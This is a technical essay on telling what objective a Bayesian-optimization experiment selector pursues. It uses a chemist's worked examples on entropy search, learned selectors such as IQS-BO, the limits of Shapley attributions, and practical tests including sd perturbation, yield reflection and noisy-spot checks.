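|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.01 | **0.80** |
| B | 64 | 6 | 1.15 | **0.25** | 0.50 |
| C | 50 | 10 | **1.63** | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Each aim leads to a different experiment. The middle column uses the original form of entropy search, which *α-PFN* writes as

gain(x) = H(location of optimum) − average of H(location of optimum after measuring x)

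where H is the entropy and the average runs over the results that the surrogate considers possible. Before the next experiment, the model gives A an 81% chance of being the best of the three, B 17% and C 2%, which is an entropy of 0.56 nats. Measuring B would cut this to 0.30 on average, because it would usually settle whether B beats A. Measuring C would seldom change the ranking, since C almost certainly loses. Other versions of entropy search target the highest achievable yield, or the yield and its location together.

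A selector can also pick the candidate most likely to be the best, rather than the one that would reveal most about which is best. IQS-BO, the learned selector by Geminiani and Klein, does this. They prove that its training loss is lowest when the network outputs each candidate's true probability of being the best in the set. A perfectly trained IQS-BO would therefore choose A, which has an 81% chance of being the best. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a selector with the third aim, trained by reinforcement learning to reduce regret, the shortfall from the best possible outcome.

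Loose wording makes the aims easy to confuse. In their 2024 preprint on ShapleyBO, Rodemann and colleagues wrote that the acquisition function describes how "informative" the optimizer considers a setting, and they called their plots of the shares over a run "informativeness paths". The 2025 version uses "attractive" in the same sentence and calls the plots "contributions curves". The newer wording is better because, with k = 1, the upper confidence bound is highest for A, which has the lowest information gain of the three by either measure. A chemist who had read that the score measures informativeness would misread A's bar chart.

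### If a person wrote the rule

There is a short argument that explanations reveal little about the aim of a fixed selector:

1. A person chose the formula that turns the surrogate's predictions into a score.
2. The software calculates this formula correctly and proposes the candidate with the highest score.
3. The selector therefore favors whatever the formula gives credit for, and anyone can read what that is.

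The formula takes the mean and standard deviation as given, so it cannot reveal a mistake in either. An explanation is more useful for finding such mistakes, because the chemist can compare the surrogate's uncertainty about each parameter with her notebook.

The second premise is the weakest. A bug, a search that stops at a lower peak or a misread convention for k can all make it false, and she can catch most of these by recalculating the score. Information-based rules are harder to recalculate because they usually have no exact formula, so the software has to approximate them, often by drawing many random functions from the surrogate. *α-PFN* points out that one fast approximation, for the rule that targets the highest achievable yield, holds only when measurements have no noise. In a noisy laboratory, a selector that used it would be designed to seek information but would calculate the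 wrong scores.

The third premise is true, but people can still misread a formula. The upper confidence bound rises with the standard deviation, but a higher standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean more information when noise varies from setting to setting. The bound also rises with the mean, so a chemist who uses it has already decided not to seek information alone.

### If a network learned the rule

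An attribution for a learned selector describes the function the network learned, not the objective it was trained on. It shows the chemist what the score responds to at one point. Two networks trained on different objectives can learn functions that agree on every training task. Their attributions on those tasks may then agree too, in which case she could not use them to tell which objective each network was trained on.

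Distance and uncertainty are an example. The chemist uses the kernel with a separate length scale for each parameter, and rescales temperature and loading to run from 0 to 1. She has made one noise-free measurement at the center, and the prior standard deviation is 1. She considers three new experiments, described by how far each is from the center.

| New experiment | Distance | sd, both length scales 0.3 | sd, temperature 0.1 and loading 1 |
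|---|---|---|---|
| Loading +0.4 | **0.40** | **0.91** | 0.38 |
| Temperature +0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.99** |
| Both +0.1 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

When the length scales are equal, the sd rises with distance, so a network that rewards distance and one that rewards uncertainty rank the three experiments identically. With several earlier experiments, the rankings no longer match exactly but still tend to agree. If every training task were of this kind, the developers would see the same results from both networks, including on new tasks from the same family. Suppose the chemist then uses both networks on a reaction that is very sensitive to temperature and hardly affected by loading, as in the last column. The uncertainty network proposes changing the temperature, but the distance network still proposes changing the loading, which is now the least uncertain of the three experiments.

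Shapley values with the center as the baseline would not expose the distance network. Its proposal leaves the temperature unchanged, so the chart would attribute the whole choice to the loading. The chart would look the same on a familiar task, where the loading was the uncertain parameter, and she might conclude that the software is exploring the loading. Attribution to the surrogate's outputs would do better, because the distance network's score doesn't respond to the surrogate's standard deviation. But some selectors, including one version of IQS-BO, have no surrogate. That version takes as input each candidate's coordinates and relation to the earlier data, so it has the information needed for either rule. Nezami and Anahideh even allow distance to replace the surrogate's variance in their exploration measures.

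Varied training tasks make such a mix-up less likely. Geminiani and Klein add functions with warped inputs, narrow peaks and flat plateaus to their training set, and the version of their network that uses a Gaussian process also receives the fitted kernel parameters, including the length scales. Using these parameters should help the network on such varied tasks, but that doesn't prove that it uses them.

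Post-hoc attributions can also misreport the model they explain, for example when they rely on combinations of inputs that never occur.

The training objective is better evidence of a selector's aim than an attribution, and developers usually publish it, although it can still mislead. *Why Pool When You Can Flow?* (2025) trains an experiment generator on an information score called BALD, but when the experiments are molecules, the reward combines BALD with drug-likeness. A chemist who knew only that the generator was trained to seek information would be surprised by its proposals. A network can also learn behavior that its reward doesn't measure, as MetaBO did when it learned to gather information.

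None of the three user studies in the previous section asked participants to work out what a selector was aiming for, so their results don't show whether a chart would help anyone do it. The tests below don't depend on charts, and a laboratory can run them on a computer before using any material.

### Changing the uncertainty and nothing else

If the software accepts a mean and an sd for each candidate, the chemist can raise the sd from 2 to 6, leave the mean alone and record how the score changes. Then she can do the reverse. Three fixed rules give quite different patterns:

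| Rule | sd 2 → 6, mean 50 | sd 2 → 6, mean 70 | Mean 50 → 70, sd 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the function | +0.80 | +0.80 | 0 |
| Upper confidence bound, k = 2 | +8 | +8 | +20 |
| Expected improvement, best yield 70 | 0.00 | +1.60 | +2.39 |

A selector designed to learn the whole function ignores the mean. Expected improvement rewards uncertainty only when the candidate has a realistic chance of beating the best yield so far. A learned selector's scores may have no unit, so a scientist should test it by checking which of two candidates it prefers. She can start with two candidates that have equal means and lower the mean of the more uncertain one until the selector ranks them equally. The reduction divided by the difference in their sds is the selector's effective k in that situation.

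If the software accepts only data, she can add a made-up result instead. A result equal to the surrogate's prediction lowers the sd nearby without changing the predicted mean anywhere, as long as the kernel's parameters stay fixed. Adding a made-up yield of 64 at B leaves B's mean at 64 and cuts its sd from 6 to 1.9. At k = 2, B's score falls from 76 to 67.8 and the proposal switches to A. If k were mistakenly set to zero, no such addition would change the proposal. She has to delete the made-up result afterwards.

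This test can miss information seeking, because a selector can ignore the sd and still seek information, as MetaBO's first experiment on the curves with two bumps showed. A selector that rewards distance will also stop favoring B, because there is now a measurement at B. To separate distance from uncertainty, she needs a case like the last column of the length-scale table, where the nearest experiment is also the most uncertain, or nearly so.

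### Ranking against computed information gain

The chemist can also simulate a few hundred situations, compute the information gain of every candidate in each, and check how closely the selector's ranking matches. She should do this separately for information gain about the function and about the optimum, and include expected improvement for comparison. In many situations all the rules choose the same experiment, so the selector's agreement with any one of them is weak evidence. The useful situations are those like A, B and C, where each rule picks a different candidate.

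The check can be exact on a small problem. *Why Pool When You Can Flow?* first tests its generator on a two-dimensional grid, where the BALD score of every cell can be computed. The generator is trained to stop in each cell with a probability proportional to that cell's score, so the researchers can compare where it stops with the scores.

A generator of this kind can only be judged over many draws. If it proposed A, B and C in proportion to their information gain about the function, it would choose C 52% of the time, B 37% and A 11%. Proposing A once would not suggest a fault, but proposing it in six of ten draws would.

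A mismatch in the ranking can also come from planning ahead. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a language model to choose experiments and rewards it for expected information gain. In one version, the reward also counts information from later steps, discounted by how far off they are. A model trained this way could rightly choose an experiment that has little value by itself. Suppose the chemist's instrument has a noise sd of 10, and a calibration run would reduce it to 2. The calibration reveals nothing about the reaction, so its immediate gain is zero. But calibrating and then running C gives 1.63 nats, while running C twice without calibration gives 0.55. A test that measures only the next step's gain would therefore fail a selector that chose the better plan.

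The same paper rewards expected gain instead of the gain from the observed result, because the latter depends on luck. Testers should also use expected gain, because with the two theories from earlier, even a good experiment will produce a misleading result one time in ten.

### Problems with known answers

In some problems, you can work out the most informative experiment without a surrogate. Suppose the yield is 40% below some unknown temperature and 70% above it, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 120 °C. The most informative first experiment is at 70 °C, because the two possible results are equally likely and either one rules out half the range. It gives 0.69 nats of information about the threshold. An experiment at 110 °C gives only 0.33 nats, because its result is 90% certain in advance. Halving the range each time locates the threshold to within 0.8 °C in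 seven experiments, whereas seven evenly spaced experiments locate it only to within 12.5 °C. A selector that maximizes yield has no reason to search for the threshold, since it can get 70% by running at 120 °C.

A selector can fail this test even when it is seeking information as well as its model allows. A Gaussian process assumes a smooth curve, for example, so a selector that follows the model's standard deviation will spread the experiments out. To find out whether the surrogate or the selection rule is at fault, the chemist can keep the surrogate and replace the learned rule with a known one. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* does this by pairing its pretrained surrogate with expected improvement and attributing any difference in performance to the learned rule.

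Another test needs no special function. The chemist reflects every yield around the prior mean of 50, so that 70 becomes 30 and 36 becomes 64, and asks for a new proposal. The surrogate's means are reflected too, but its sds stay the same. A selector that seeks information about the whole function should propose the same experiment as before, because its choice doesn't depend on whether a yield is good. For A, B and C the reflected means are 30, 36 and 50. Information gain chooses C both times. The upper confidence bound at k = 2 switches from B to C, which shows that its choice does depend on whether yields are good. This test can't identify a selector that seeks information about where the optimum is, because reflecting the yields moves the optimum.

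The test resembles an argument by Bengio and colleagues. In one of their examples, a predictor's forecasts can push a system left or right. A predictor that must treat the two directions alike cannot steer the system towards a target on one side. They point out that it could still steer towards the exact center, because mirroring doesn't move the center. The chemist's version has the same gap, because a selector that favored yields near 50 would pass. She can check for this by adding 10 points to every yield and to the prior mean, which should not change the choices of a selector that only seeks information. A selector with k = 5 also chooses C both times, so she should repeat the test on other data.

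She can also tell the software that only one experiment is left. A selector rewarded for the best yield it measures should then stop exploring and choose something like A, while one designed to learn about the optimum should still choose B. This test works only if the selector takes the remaining budget as an input, as MetaBO does.

### A noisy spot

The last test catches selectors that treat scatter as something to learn from. The chemist creates two candidates with the same mean:

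| | Epistemic sd | Noise sd | Total sd | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy spot | 1 | 10 | **10.05** | 0.005 |
| Quiet spot | 4 | 2 | 4.47 | **0.80** |

The total sd, √(epistemic² + noise²), is the spread she should expect in the next reading. A selector that favors high total sd will propose the noisy spot, where the model's uncertainty about the true yield is already only about a point and another reading would barely reduce it. She would need 400 readings there to gain as much information as one reading at the quiet spot.

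The formulas for entropy search show how to avoid this trap. One version calculates the entropy of the next reading and subtracts the entropy that would remain if the optimum were known. The first term alone favors the noisy spot, with 3.73 nats against 2.92. But noise raises both terms, because it would be there even if the optimum were known, so it largely cancels out.

A learned selector's inputs may not separate measurement noise from uncertainty that another experiment could reduce. One version of IQS-BO takes as input five summary numbers of a pretrained network's prediction for each candidate. If those numbers describe the next reading with its noise included, the selector has to infer from the rest of its input how much of the spread is noise.

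The surrogate can cause the same symptom. If it assumes equal noise everywhere, it may treat the scatter at the noisy spot as real changes in yield, shorten its length scale and give a high epistemic sd around that spot. A selector that correctly follows information gain would then keep returning there. The chemist should run the test once with the two sds entered directly and once with raw data. If the selector fails only with raw data, the surrogate is the cause.

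### Passing the tests is not a proof

A critic can object that tests like these cover only the cases someone tried. The distance network would have passed every test if the tests had used only tasks with equal length scales. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their theorem's assumption that dangerous predictors are rare. They write that experiments could refute this assumption but could not establish it without further argument about the structure of the problem.

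If a chemist draws 300 simulated situations at random and the selector behaves correctly in all of them, she can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such situations. She can't assume the same for reactions unlike those she simulated. This limit matters less for a selector that uses a fixed formula, because the formula covers every case and she only has to check that the software follows it.

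With a learned selector, she can also check each proposal as it arrives. The surrogate gives the standard deviation of every candidate, so the software can compute the information gain of the proposal and of the alternatives. She might hold back any proposal with less than half the highest gain. If she wanted to learn the whole function, B would pass with 71% of C's gain, and she would hold back A, which has 21%. This way she doesn't have to trust the selector in cases that nobody tested. LawZero describes a similar division of labor for the Scientist AI, in which a neutral estimator checks the system's creative part. A written threshold is also the kind of explicit criterion that Bengio and colleagues require for choices outside the predictor.

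The check would hold back the calibration run, so someone has to be able to approve exceptions. It also relies on the surrogate's standard deviation and noise estimate. If the surrogate mistakes a noisy spot for an unexplored one, the computed gain will be too high, and the check may approve a proposal based on the same mistake.
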